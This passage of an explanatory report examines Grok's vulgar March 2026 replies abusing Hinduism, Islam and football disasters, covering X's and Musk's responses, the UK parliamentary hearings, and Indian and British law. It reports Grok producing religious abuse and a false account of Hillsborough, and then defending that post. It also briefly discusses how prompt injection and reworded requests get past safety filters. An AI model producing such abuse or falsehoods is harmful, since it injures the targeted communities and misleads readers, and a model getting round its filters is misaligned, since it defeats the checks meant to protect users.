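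The ADL's study compared Grok's safeguards with those of its rivals, and Grok did badly. But the chats covered anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist material, so the study does not measure hatred of Muslims or Hindus. The ADL also looked at whether models recognised and rebutted harmful theories, and a model that fails to challenge a conspiracy theory about bankers might still refuse to write a slur. The ADL designed its chats to resemble those of average users, whereas the people behind the March requests wanted abuse.

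### What a filter would let through

A filter on Grok's replies has to find a small amount of abuse among many harmless jokes. Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of the requests in their sample as humour, including users asking Grok to roast them, and 0.4% as harassment.

In an invented example, users make 100,000 requests for rude jokes over one weekend, and 2,000 of Grok's drafts abuse a religious group. A filter that misses 5% of abusive drafts stops 1,900 and lets 100 through. If it misses 20%, 400 get through, which is more than enough for a news report. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of the 98,000 harmless drafts, 980 requests for a joke go unfilled.

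Such miss rates are realistic. xAI reported in the Grok 4.1 model card that its input filter for dangerous biology questions missed 3% of direct requests and 20% of requests containing prompt injection, which is text meant to trick the system. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. Religious abuse is probably harder to detect, because the same sentence can be an insult in one thread and a quotation from a hate-crime trial in another.

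Users can also reword a request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real users can do better because they can learn from each failure about what the filter catches.

Blocking every request that contains the word "vulgar" would be simpler, but users could easily get around it by writing "filthy", misspelling the word, asking in Hindi or telling Grok not to hold back. The block would also stop students from asking about Vulgar Latin or vulgar fractions, and a Hindu user from asking whether a vulgar post about a temple broke X's rules.

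## How X and Elon Musk responded

X deleted some of Grok's posts over the weekend of 7 and 8 March 2026 without publicly explaining what caused them. On Monday 9 March, Wifredo Fernández, a member of X's government-affairs staff, told British MPs that engineers were investigating. No findings have become public, and no press report quotes Musk on the attacks on Hinduism and Islam.

### Which posts X removed

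X had deleted posts by Sunday afternoon at the prompting of Sky News, which did not list them. They probably included the replies about religion, since Sky's report opened with those, but nobody has confirmed this. Sports Illustrated reported that the posts about Hillsborough, the Munich air crash and Diogo Jota came down later the same day, after Liverpool and Manchester United had complained. Other posts were still up on Monday.

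X seems to have dealt with the posts that people reported and left others alone. It could have searched for the rest itself, because they all came from one account and many of them answered requests containing the same word. Waiting for complaints also favoured the football clubs. No report mentions a Hindu or Muslim organisation complaining to X, and a reply that only a dozen people read may never have been reported.

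Fernández told the MPs that X had "actioned" the posts, which can mean more than deleting them. *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), a letter sent to Parliament the next month, lists the possible enforcement actions as removing content, suspending accounts, restricting a post's visibility and adding labels or warnings. X may have chosen one of the milder measures for the posts that were still visible on Monday, or may not yet have dealt with them.

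He also wrote that anything the @Grok account posts must comply with X's rules, and that breaking them can lead to suspension. Those rules forbid attacking people because of protected characteristics. Abuse of Muslims or Hindus as people would ordinarily break such a rule, but a coarse joke about a god might not. There is no sign that X suspended Grok's account in March.

### The first reports of an investigation

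On Sunday, the only source for the claim that X was investigating internally was Harris's video for Sky. *X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (Khanna, 2026) included no reply from X or xAI. On Monday, Inside World Football wrote that X "is understood to be reviewing the issue", wording journalists usually use when no one will confirm something on the record. Fernández became the first company employee to do so that afternoon.

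### The hearing of 9 March

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had called X, Meta and TikTok to give evidence about disinformation by foreign states, and Grok was not on the agenda. The committee's official transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that MPs asked 85 questions before anyone mentioned the chatbot.

Edward Morello, a Liberal Democrat, then brought up the sexualised images of January. Fernández agreed that the episode had been "unacceptable" and said X had taken a range of measures to prevent another. The committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, came in at that point. "Another scandal broke this morning in relation to Grok," she said, and described it as the use of AI to generate "the most appalling and offensive messages to Hillsborough victims". (The story had in fact broken over the weekend.)

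In a two-sentence reply, Fernández said he understood that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses" and that X had acted on those posts under its policies. He said its engineering teams were investigating to "ensure that it does not happen again", a phrase he had used a moment earlier about the January images.

Thornberry's next question was about the National Security Act. No one asked how many posts there had been, what had caused them or when the engineers would report.

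No one mentioned Hinduism or Islam during the session. The closest the MPs came was their final question, about AI-generated propaganda for the jihadist group Daesh (Islamic State). Carroll's report for Sky can give a different impression because it described the religious posts and then said that MPs had asked about "the recent spate of posts". Fernández may still have intended his promise to cover all the vulgar replies.

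He called the replies unacceptable, admitting that something had gone wrong, but did not apologise or express regret to the Hillsborough families or anyone else. The fuller phrase in Carroll's report, "We agree that it was unacceptable", comes from his answer about the January images.

Sky described Fernández as head of global government affairs, which would put him in charge of the whole department, but the transcript lists him as Head of Americas, Global Government Affairs. When another MP asked whether X tested its recommendation algorithm for political bias, he said he was not part of the engineering team and could not describe its tests. His evidence establishes that X knew about the Hillsborough posts and had told engineers to look into them, but he was poorly placed to explain the cause.

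The committee had trouble finding anyone at X to question. Thornberry said that the company's British representative seemed to be on maternity leave and that another contact sounded like a bot. Fernández replied that the supposed bot was an email address for his team, and that his title was "ceremonial" because a small staff worked across countries. A temple or mosque with a complaint about Grok is unlikely to have found X easier to reach.

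### The second hearing and the April letter

X appeared before Parliament again on 24 March, this time at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had attended the first hearing as a guest fifteen days earlier and heard Fernández say that engineers were investigating. None of the 125 questions in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) concerns the vulgar posts, whether about religion or football, and Fernández did not raise them himself.

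The MPs did question Fernández about other failures of Grok. Emily Darlington said a researcher had asked the chatbot how a stalker would follow a former partner, and it had given step-by-step instructions. Fernández offered to take the example back to his team. Darlington objected that MPs did not want to keep reporting such answers afterwards, and that the company should have prevented them when it designed the product. Fernández agreed. Her objection also applies to the March posts, which X removed only after people had seen them.

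He gave a specific answer about the January images. When Darlington asked whether Grok could still undress women in pictures for users outside Britain, he said X had disabled this worldwide. That went further than the measure Khanna described, under which xAI had blocked users only in places where such images were illegal. IBTimes UK was still reporting explicit material in June. X never made a comparable claim about vulgar text.

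Fernández's letter of 24 April answered points that the committee had asked X to follow up, including what would stop people using Grok to facilitate violence against women and girls. His answer on that point is the fullest description of Grok's safeguards that X gave Parliament, though he wrote that "X understands that xAI has designed" them, as if Grok were another firm's product. He listed refusal training, system prompts, and filters for "certain risk categories".

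He did not say whether religious hatred was one of those categories. The letter does not mention the March investigation, but this is weak evidence of concealment because the committee had not asked about it. The public could not read the letter for almost two months, because the committee did not publish it until 17 June (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from X*, 2026).

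The letter also mentions settings that could have helped some of the people targeted. A user can limit replies to accounts named in the original post. A temple that limited replies to its festival photographs would keep strangers from tagging Grok underneath them, but it would also stop worshippers from commenting. The setting does not prevent abuse of a religion in someone else's thread.

### Musk on truth and on vulgar roasts

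On Saturday 7 March, Musk posted on X: "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe." He wrote this the day before Sky published its report and two days before Fernández spoke to MPs, so it can't have been a reply to the British government's condemnation. It reads like a defiant reply in Sky's report because Sky quoted it at the end, after the condemnation.

Grok's vulgar roasts of politicians were already circulating by then, and Musk was among the targets. It is unknown whether he had seen any of the replies about religion or football. Grok published its false account of Hillsborough that Saturday evening, but no report gives the hour of Musk's post, so it isn't clear which came first. Either way, the false account undermined Musk's claim within a day. The claim is less relevant to the religious posts, because profanities about a faith are mostly neither true nor false.

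Fernández separated Musk's posts from the company's conduct. At the science committee on 24 March, an MP asked him about Musk's support for a political party, and he replied that Musk takes part in the public conversation "individually". Another MP, Kit Malthouse, repeatedly asked him who decided X's policies. Fernández named the safety team, then its leaders, and finally said, "I think we all understand who the owner of the company is." Asked whether Musk was directly involved in producing the policies, he said yes, "as any leader of a company would be". So Musk's remarks about Grok were not company statements, although he had the final say over how it behaved.

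An earlier remark by Musk is more relevant to the March posts. Around Christmas 2025, a clip circulated on X in which he recommended Grok as party entertainment. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* quotes him telling people to ask for a "vulgar roast" of someone and promising an "epic" one. He said they could then push it further with "make it even more vulgar" and "use forbidden words".

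An account that often promotes Musk's companies shared the clip on 26 December, about ten weeks before enough users were asking Grok for vulgar comments for the press to notice. Their wording was much like Musk's. They may have learned it from him, but none of the reports on the March requests mentions the clip, and "vulgar" is a common enough word that users could have chosen it on their own. Musk was talking about teasing guests at a party, and nothing in the quoted remarks suggests using Grok to insult a religion. Still, users who asked for vulgarity in March were using the product in a way its chief executive had advertised, which makes it harder to treat the requests as an abuse that nobody at the company could have foreseen.

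### Whether xAI changed Grok afterwards

No announcement of a new safeguard against vulgar requests has come to light, from that weekend or since. By contrast, after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI apologised, took the chatbot offline for a time and removed the instructions it blamed, The Decoder reported.

xAI could have changed the system prompt in March without telling anyone. An edit might in principle be visible among the prompts that, according to The Decoder (2025), the company posts on the code-sharing site GitHub. No report identifies one made in response to the vulgar posts, and Willison had already found those public files incomplete.

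The company may have had a reason to keep quiet. Fernández told the Foreign Affairs Committee that he could not explain in detail how X detects networks of fake accounts, because that would give "bad actors playbooks" for getting round the controls. Describing a filter for religious abuse would carry the same risk. But xAI could have said what went wrong, or how many replies it had removed, without describing a filter.

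Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Onwurah asked Fernández whether she could use X's data service to find out how often people had posted an offensive word, and he said she could. Researchers pay for that service based on how much they use it. A researcher could count the surviving Grok replies that contain a given swear word, but would probably miss the ones X has deleted, which are likely to include the worst.

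In October 2026 X gave Ofcom, the UK media regulator, its first quarterly report on how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terror content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. X was reviewing users' reports faster. Ofcom remained worried about how effectively X removed illegal material, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also reported. The quarterly reports cover moderation across the whole platform, and Grok's replies are only a small share of its posts.

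### The roast of Billie Eilish

The best evidence of how Grok treated vulgar requests later in the year comes from Musk. On 27 August 2026, the singer Billie Eilish advertised a new perfume on X. Two days later, Musk replied to the post and asked Grok for a vulgar roast of Eilish for criticising capitalism and "stolen land" while selling perfume and living in luxury. PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* prints the exchange.

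Grok's first answer was three dry sentences about inconsistency, with no swearing. Musk called it "boring" and "far too short", and told the chatbot to be "at least a little vulgar, longer and wittier". Grok then mocked the price of her house and her perfume, using one swear word in a pun on "eau de parfum". Musk wrote that this was "a little better".

So xAI had no blanket block on the word "vulgar" that applied to Musk's account at the end of August. If the block Sky suspected in March ever existed, it had ended by then or had never covered everyone.

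The exchange doesn't show that Grok would still attack a religion. Musk asked it to mock one named adult over her opinions and money. Grok mentioned the Tongva, an Indigenous people of the Los Angeles area, only as the land's former owners and did not insult them. A filter for hatred against religious or ethnic groups would not have applied to the reply, so Grok could have written it whether or not xAI had fixed the fault behind the March posts. Musk also asked for only "a little" vulgarity, while users in March told Grok not to hold back. Finding out whether the fault remained would require repeated requests about religions from ordinary accounts, worded like those in March, and no one has published such a test.

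## Reactions in India and what Indian law says

Indian news sites reported Grok's abuse of Hinduism and Islam within a day, but the reports found repeat Sky News and Reuters. No Indian minister or official is on record about the posts, and no notice to X or police complaint has come to light. The lack of a known official response is surprising because India's IT ministry, MeitY, contacted X about Grok's swearing in March 2025 and threatened the company with legal action in January 2026.

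### Indian coverage in March 2026

LatestLY's article reports official reactions only from Britain. Business Today's report mentions posts "surrounding religion" but does not name Hinduism or Islam. It gives more space to football and compares the episode with one in February 2024, when Google's image generator drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazi soldiers. Neither article quotes an Indian politician, a religious organisation or an identifiable Indian user of X. Both mention the January scandal over sexualised images, but not that the Indian government had ordered X to act on it.

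The opening paragraphs of the Reuters story describe "hate-filled, racist posts" without naming a religion, so an Indian editor who had only that story could easily have missed the connection to India. Nobody had published the wording of any of the posts about religion either, so Indian journalists had nothing to show politicians or religious leaders.

No Hindi-language report on the March posts has turned up, although Grok had been big news in Hindi two months earlier. OECD's *X Removes Obscene AI-Generated Content After Government Warning* (2026), an entry in its database of AI harms, links to more than 20 Hindi articles about the January images. One is from Panchjanya, a weekly close to the RSS, India's largest Hindu nationalist organisation. Such outlets would have had an obvious interest in a chatbot that insulted Hinduism. Regional papers and television channels are hard to search,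 however, so some may have carried the story.

No statement by a Hindu organisation has surfaced, and it is unclear whether any of India's Muslim organisations commented. The ministry may have acted without announcing it. Its contact with X in March 2025 became public only through unnamed sources. Indian rules also require blocking orders under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, the country's main internet law, to be kept confidential.

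### The Hindi insults of March 2025

Grok became famous in India because of an exchange in March 2025 with an X user called Toka, who asked it to name "my 10 best mutuals" (accounts that follow each other) and swore at it when it didn't answer. Grok then supplied ten names along with some misogynistic insults in Hindi. According to the BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* (2025), Grok later wrote that it had been "just having fun, but lost control", and that reply drew two million views. Other users set out to provoke it, and the Delhi police asked it whether it had ever had a traffic ticket.

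Users soon moved on to politics. Grok called the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi more honest than Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which delighted critics of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Pratik Sinha, founder of the fact-checking site Alt News, told the BBC that asking Grok questions would not get anyone into trouble. Nikhil Pahwa, who edits the technology-policy site MediaNama, thought people were making too much of the replies. He thought Grok was abusive because it had learned from abusive content on X.

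On 19 March, ministry sources said in PTI's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* that they were talking to X "to find out why it is happening". A day later, ANI's *Meity has not sent any notice to X or Grok* reported that officials were still trying to work out which law the chatbot was breaking. (PTI and ANI are Indian news agencies.)

Officials disagreed with Sinha that users were safe. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the government had told X it might act against the platform and against people who asked such questions. It also cited a Hindustan Times report that officials could not decide whether responsibility for a reply lay with the user who wrote the prompt, xAI, which built the model, or X, which gave people access to it. One official complained that "the user prompts are not always visible". Anyone investigating the religious posts of March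 2026 would have faced the same two problems, and no answer from the 2025 talks has become public.

In 2025, the government objected mainly to Grok's profanity, according to a report in The Hindu that The Wire cited. That makes the lack of any public response in 2026 harder to explain, since the later posts reportedly combined profanity with attacks on religion.

### Grok "chooses" Hinduism

In July 2025, about a week after Grok's antisemitic posts, X user Nadeem Shaikh asked Grok to name the one religion it would follow if it were human. Grok chose Sanatan Dharma, a name many Hindus use for their religion, and ended its reply with "Jai Shree Ram" ("victory to Lord Ram"), a devotional greeting that is also a Hindu nationalist slogan. Screenshots drew more than a million views, according to ThePrint's *Grok chooses Sanatan Dharma*.

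Hindu and right-wing pages renamed the chatbot "Maharishi Grok", using a title that means "great sage", and called the reply its *ghar wapsi*, or homecoming, a term Hindu nationalists use for conversion to Hinduism. Dilip Mandal, an adviser in the information and broadcasting ministry, wrote that AI had declared India's religious tradition "the best spiritual philosophy in the world". Sanjeev Newar, a writer on the Vedas with more than 170,000 followers, praised Grok after previously attacking it for relying on colonial-era scholarship.

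Shaikh described himself as an "ex-Muslim" in his profile and often posted crude attacks on Muslims. A Muslim reading the thread could reasonably have seen the question as part of a campaign. The historian Hindol Sengupta defended the answer as correct and said it was foolish to treat it as a matter of left and right. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, a research organisation in Bengaluru, said such statements were deductions from patterns in the training data and had nothing to do with wisdom.

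Grok's other answers support Gurumurthy. In February 2025 it had named Sikhism as the religion to rule the Earth, and in another reply, quoted by ThePrint, it leaned "towards Islam" because the first word of the Quran revealed to Muhammad was "Read". These three different answers to much the same question show no settled preference. Still, people who had celebrated Grok's endorsement of Hinduism had reason to feel insulted when it posted abuse about their religion eight months later, though the available coverage does not report whether they did.

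### MeitY's order of January 2026

The ministry acted openly when users had Grok undress women in photographs. On 2 January 2026 its Cyber Laws Division sent a notice to the chief compliance officer of X's Indian operations, according to S.S. Rana & Co.'s *Concerns Mount Around AI Guardrails As Grok Goes On An Undressing Spree* (2026). According to Sinha's *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (2026), the ministry demanded that X immediately stop the creation and spread of illegal material, suspend or delete the accounts of users who broke the rules, and audit how Grok processed prompts and generated images.

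The ministry gave X 72 hours, until Monday 5 January, to report what action it had taken. The notice warned of "strict legal consequences against your platform, its responsible officers and the users", as quoted in The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content* (2026). Outlook Business' *India Warns X of ‘Safe Harbour’ Loss after Grok-Generated Obscene Images Spread* reported that the ministry also warned X it could lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what users post.

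X asked for and received two more days to reply. Its reply was long, and an official quoted by LexisNexis (2026) on 7 January said that X insisted it was "in compliance" with Indian law. "They have not given us specifics," the official added. X had described its moderation policies and the content it had removed, but the ministry also wanted to know what in Grok's design would prevent a repeat. The ministry wrote to X again, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*.

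By Saturday 10 January, officials were telling the Deccan Herald that X had "accepted its mistake", Sinha reported. According to the OECD entry, X had blocked more than 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. The ministry had obtained this response in eight days without going to court.

A similar notice in March could have required X to explain why Grok had abused two religions, which X has never done publicly. Sinha suggests that MeitY may have held back because its tone had softened since the Trump administration began opposing the regulation of American technology companies. It had once sent law-enforcement officials to deliver notices. The March posts were also harder to judge legally, because officials could see that the January images were obscene and therefore illegal, but to decide whether an insult to a religion is a crime in India, they would also have to establish what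 somebody intended.

### Two offences that require intent

India's criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, replaced the colonial-era penal code in July 2024 and kept its main offences on religious speech. Section 299 covers anyone who insults or tries to insult the religion or religious beliefs of a class of Indian citizens, including by electronic means. The prosecution must prove a "deliberate and malicious intention" to outrage that class's religious feelings. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine or both.

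The Supreme Court upheld the older version of this offence in 1957, in a case brought by the magazine editor Ramji Lal Modi, because it punished only aggravated insults, not careless ones. The court applied that distinction in 2017 to a magazine cover showing the cricketer M. S. Dhoni as the god Vishnu, holding branded products. It found no malicious intention and ended the case against Dhoni.

Section 196 covers words that promote enmity, hatred or ill will between groups on grounds such as religion, race, language or caste. It also carries up to three years in prison, or five if the offence takes place in a place of worship. The Supreme Court has held that intention is essential here too, although the section does not use the phrase "deliberate and malicious". In *Bilal Ahmed Kaloo* (1997), the court added that at least two communities must be involved, so stirring up the feelings of one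 group without reference to another is not enough.

A court also can't take up a case under either section unless the central or state government has approved the prosecution. In March 2025, the Supreme Court threw out a police case against the MP Imran Pratapgarhi over a poem and told judges to assess words by their effect on reasonable, strong-minded people, not on those who see danger in every criticism.

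### Who could have the required intent?

Suppose a family in Jaipur posts photos of its celebrations of Holi, the Hindu spring festival. A stranger in Delhi replies, tags Grok, and tells it to be vulgar about the Hindu gods and not to hold back. Grok posts a sexual insult about one of the gods and adds that his worshippers deserve contempt.

The easiest person to charge is the stranger who prompted Grok, because they chose the target and made the request where worshippers would see the answer. Telling a machine to write an insult is a little like dictating an abusive letter to a typist. The prosecution could also cite the stranger's other posts, since a history of abusing Hindus would help prove malice.

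The defence would answer that Grok, unlike a typist, generated its own words. The stranger could say that the request was for a rude joke about mythology and that the contempt for worshippers came from the model. This argument would be stronger if the request said only "be vulgar about this", and weaker if it spelled out the insult or if the stranger saw Grok's first answer and asked for something worse.

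A charge under section 196 would be harder to prove against the stranger, because the reply abuses Hindus without mentioning any other community. The prosecution could point to a second community if the stranger had asked Grok to write as a Muslim mocking Hindus.

Indian criminal law applies to people and companies, so xAI can be a defendant but Grok, which is a program, can't. In *Iridium India Telecom v Motorola* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a company can be prosecuted for a crime that requires intent, based on the intent of the people who control it. A prosecutor would point out that Musk had recommended asking Grok for a "vulgar roast", and that xAI had known since July 2025 that Grok could produce religious hatred.

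That evidence suggests that xAI was careless about a known danger, not that it deliberately sought to outrage Hindus. No one at the company saw the reply before Grok posted it, and xAI trained its models to refuse some requests. The answer might change if executives had discussed such replies and decided to keep them because they drew attention, but there is no public evidence of that.

Proving X's own intent would be even harder if the company only hosted the reply. If officials told X about the reply and X refused to remove it, a prosecutor could argue that the company had adopted the insult as its own. But in March X removed the posts that Sky flagged, which would make that argument difficult.

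### Does safe harbour cover text that Grok wrote?

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects an intermediary, such as a social network or an internet provider, from liability for "third party information" that it hosts or transmits. To qualify, a platform that does more than provide access must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. It must also follow the government's due diligence rules. It loses the protection if it helps to commit the unlawful act or fails to remove material promptly after a court order or an official notification.

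X could argue that a reply from Grok meets these conditions because the stranger in Delhi started the exchange and chose the thread where the answer would appear, and software wrote the answer without any employee choosing the words. The Act's definition of an intermediary includes search engines, which also use software to select what people see. X could also argue that being liable for every sentence Grok produced would give it reason to block ordinary questions about religion along with the abuse.

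The argument against X starts from the words "third party", because Grok wrote the insult and the stranger only gave it an instruction. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* (2026) notes that a chatbot's output depends on its training data, internal settings and filters, all of which the platform controls. It cites two Delhi High Court rulings, from 2016 and 2018, that distinguished passive intermediaries from active ones, which may lose their immunity. Section 11 of the Act also helps the case against X, because it attributes an electronic record to the originator if the record came from a system that the originator, or someone acting for it, had programmed to operate automatically. That provision mainly serves electronic contracts and notices, but its wording fits Grok's account fairly well.

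The Calcutta High Court has already considered a similar question about ChatGPT, in a case where the marketplace IndiaMart accused OpenAI of unfairly discriminating against it and disparaging it. The court refused IndiaMart's request for interim relief but took the preliminary view that ChatGPT's ability to generate text made it an originator and not an intermediary, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?*. The judge called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for a trial with expert evidence. The preliminary finding is a bad sign for X, although the case concerned business, not religion, and the finding would not bind a court in Delhi or Rajasthan.

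X might try to separate itself from xAI. DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* says a platform may remain an intermediary if it only gives access to an AI tool that another company develops, deploys and operates independently. Fernández made a similar argument in his April letter to the British Parliament. But SpaceX owned both businesses, and Grok was built into X's menus and threads, so it would be hard to call it an independent tool that X merely hosted.

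The better reading of section 79 is therefore that its safe harbour doesn't protect the company from liability for Grok's own reply. It would still protect X when other users post screenshots of that reply. Even without safe harbour, the company could be convicted only if a prosecutor proved the intention that section 299 or 196 requires.

The government has not taken a firm position on whether AI chatbots count as intermediaries. When the MP Manish Tewari asked in July 2026, Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, replied that it depended on the service provided and the functions performed, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function* (2026). The ambiguity is useful to the ministry. When it threatened in January to take away X's safe harbour over Grok's images, it was treating the company as an intermediary with that protection to lose. If a court ruled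 that Grok's output had never qualified, the ministry would lose that threat but gain a more direct route to holding the company liable.

### The takedown rules in force that weekend

New rules on AI content and takedowns came into force on 20 February 2026, about two weeks before the posts. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government information portal, lists the other deadlines for platforms to act: two hours for complaints about nudity or impersonation, 36 hours for certain other removal requests, and seven days for complaints in general.

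These deadlines apply to text as well as images. The rules require platforms to forbid content that is ethnically objectionable, or that promotes religious enmity with intent to incite violence. The family in Jaipur could complain about the reply to X's grievance officer on either ground, and X would probably have 36 hours to respond. If an authorised official sent a notice instead, X would have three hours.

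The new rules also require platforms to use technical measures to stop users from creating or spreading unlawful "synthetically generated information", and to label the lawful kind. The duty to prevent unlawful content would have suited the March episode because it applies before anyone is insulted, but the definition covers only audio and visual material that looks or sounds real. An earlier draft could have included text, according to Mondaq's *AI and Accountability*, and the ministry's guidance now says pure text is not covered. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, notes an exception for text that creates a false document or false electronic record, which might cover a forged police order but not an insult to a god.

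India could therefore have ordered X to delete the reply within three hours, but the new preventive duty did not require X to stop Grok from writing it. MeitY could also have again demanded an audit, as it did in January, although its power to do so is disputed. According to Supreme Court Observer, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, argues that the ministry has no authority to issue general compliance directions under the Act or its rules. The group would prefer specific legislation on safe design, including compulsory tests in which people try to make a system misbehave.

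Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, called the three-hour deadline "the most aggressive timeline for any jurisdiction in the world" in NPR's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026). He said that a user had practically no chance of getting a court to stop even a perverse order in that time. NPR gives the example of Dr Nimo Yadav, a satirical X account run by Prateek Sharma, which was affected by the takedowns in March 2026, the same month as Grok's posts. By April, MeitY had proposed further rules that would restrict creators and make platforms directly accountable for what they host.

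## Reactions in Britain and other countries, and the law there

The British government condemned Grok's posts on the day Sky News reported them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for online safety, told Sky News that the posts were "sickening and irresponsible" and went against "British values and decency". It added that the law already regulates chatbots that let users share content, and promised to "act decisively" where AI services did too little to keep users safe. Its statement did not mention Hinduism or Islam.

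### Complaints from clubs and an American objection

Liverpool tried to get the Hillsborough post removed, and Manchester United reported posts about the Munich air crash. Ilsley's *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X over posts* quotes some of the users' requests. One user told Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota", and another asked for a post about Manchester United supporters that would "really try to offend them". These requests matter legally because several British offences depend on what the person responsible intended.

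Ian Byrne, the Liverpool MP, found it "shocking and upsetting" that Grok could produce such language on a major platform, GB News reported. Sky News reported that Rangers and Ofcom were aware of the posts, but not what either planned to do.

It is unclear whether any Muslim or Hindu organisation in Britain issued a statement about the posts. The closest thing on record came two months later, when Tell MAMA, a British group that records anti-Muslim incidents, commented on X's handling of hateful content in general.

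The American libertarian magazine Reason objected to the British government's response. Its article *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026) held the users responsible for the posts and accused Britain of wanting to censor the chatbot. The department had exposed itself to this accusation by giving "hatred and abusive material" as examples of illegal content, since much abuse is legal in Britain. But there is no sign that the government or Ofcom ordered X to delete anything that weekend. The known requests came from the clubs and Sky News.

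### Does the Online Safety Act cover what Grok writes?

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content. Ofcom lists X's main duties in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its page on the case it opened in January. X must assess the risk that people will see illegal content on its service. For the most serious kinds, which the Act calls "priority" content, it must also take proportionate measures to keep people from seeing them, and remove them quickly once it knows about them. Priority content includes stirring up racial or religious hatred, but X can leave up adults' posts that are merely offensive.

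The Act applies to text as well as images, but it doesn't cover everything a chatbot writes. In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the illegal-content duties apply to AI material if users share it with each other or find it through a search. They don't apply to a private conversation in which the chatbot doesn't search the web. According to the law firm Katten, AI-generated content that users share on social networks is regulated in the same way as content written by people.

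It is less clear whether the Act covers Grok's public replies, because Grok's own account posts them, not a user. Two provisions might cover them. One treats a bot as a user, but only if the platform's provider doesn't control it. Grok and X belong to the same company, so this provision probably doesn't apply. The other treats content as a user's own if the user made it with an automated tool. This fits better, because someone who tags Grok and tells it whom to insult is using a tool in much this way. Ofcom has acted as if the Act applies, since its investigation concerns images made and shared through the Grok account on X.

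Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. On 16 February, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a plan to close what City AM called the "chatbot loophole". This gap did not affect the March insults, which were in public threads on X, where the Act already applied.

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. The court must be satisfied that the order is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom said it was unlikely to make such requests routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

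Sky News mentioned both penalties on the day the story broke, but either would come only after a long process. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. It would also have to show that X's systems were inadequate, which a few illegal posts don't prove.

### Was the football post hate speech?

Grok had defended its Hillsborough post by denying that it was "hate speech under UK law". No British statute defines "hate speech". The nearest equivalents are the offences of stirring up hatred, which in England and Wales cover race, religion and sexual orientation. Grok's claim was correct on this narrow point, because Liverpool supporters are not a group defined by any of those characteristics.

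Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public network, or to cause one to be sent. The second part fits a user who gets a chatbot to write the insult. The message does not have to target a protected group. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), a case about racist phone messages to an MP's office, the House of Lords held that the sender must have intended the words to be grossly offensive to the people they concerned, or known that they might be. A user who asks Grok for a vulgar post about Liverpool fans and tells it to include Hillsborough would struggle to deny knowing that the post might grossly offend them.

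The Public Order Act 1986 also makes it an offence to use threatening, abusive or insulting words with intent to cause harassment, alarm or distress, if somebody actually suffers one of these. The user who wanted to "really try to offend" Manchester United fans had stated an intention in writing, though a court might distinguish an intention to offend from an intention to cause distress.

Prosecutors have used public-order law against people who mock Hillsborough. In 2023, a Manchester United supporter wore a shirt with the number 97 and the words "Not Enough" to the FA Cup final. He admitted displaying threatening or abusive writing likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress, and the court fined him £1,000 and banned him from matches for four years. The offence required someone within sight of the words who was likely to be distressed, so it is easier to apply in a stadium than on a social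 network. Grok distinguished his kind of case from "prompted" banter, but the statute contains no such distinction. Nobody is known to have faced charges over the football posts.

### The harder question about Islam and Hinduism

The religious posts may not have been a crime in England and Wales, because Parliament made the religious offence much narrower than the racial one. Under Grok's own test, however, they look like the more obvious crime. Grok also referred to "UK law", although the law differs within the United Kingdom.

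| Offence of stirring up hatred | Words it covers | What the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Racial hatred, England and Wales | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Intent, or that hatred was likely |
| Religious hatred, England and Wales | Threatening only | Intent |
| Racial hatred, Scotland | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Intent, or that hatred was likely |
| Religious hatred, Scotland | Threatening or abusive | Intent |
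| Racial or religious hatred, Northern Ireland | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Intent, or that hatred or fear was likely |

Parliament left this gap in England and Wales deliberately. Tony Blair's government had wanted to extend the racial offence to religion largely unchanged. Comedians including Rowan Atkinson argued that this would make jokes about religion dangerous. The House of Lords rewrote the bill, and in January 2006 the government lost the deciding Commons vote by one. The resulting law also explicitly protects "ridicule, insult or abuse" of religions and of their followers' beliefs and practices. Two years later, Parliament abolished the crime of blasphemy, which had protected only Christianity.

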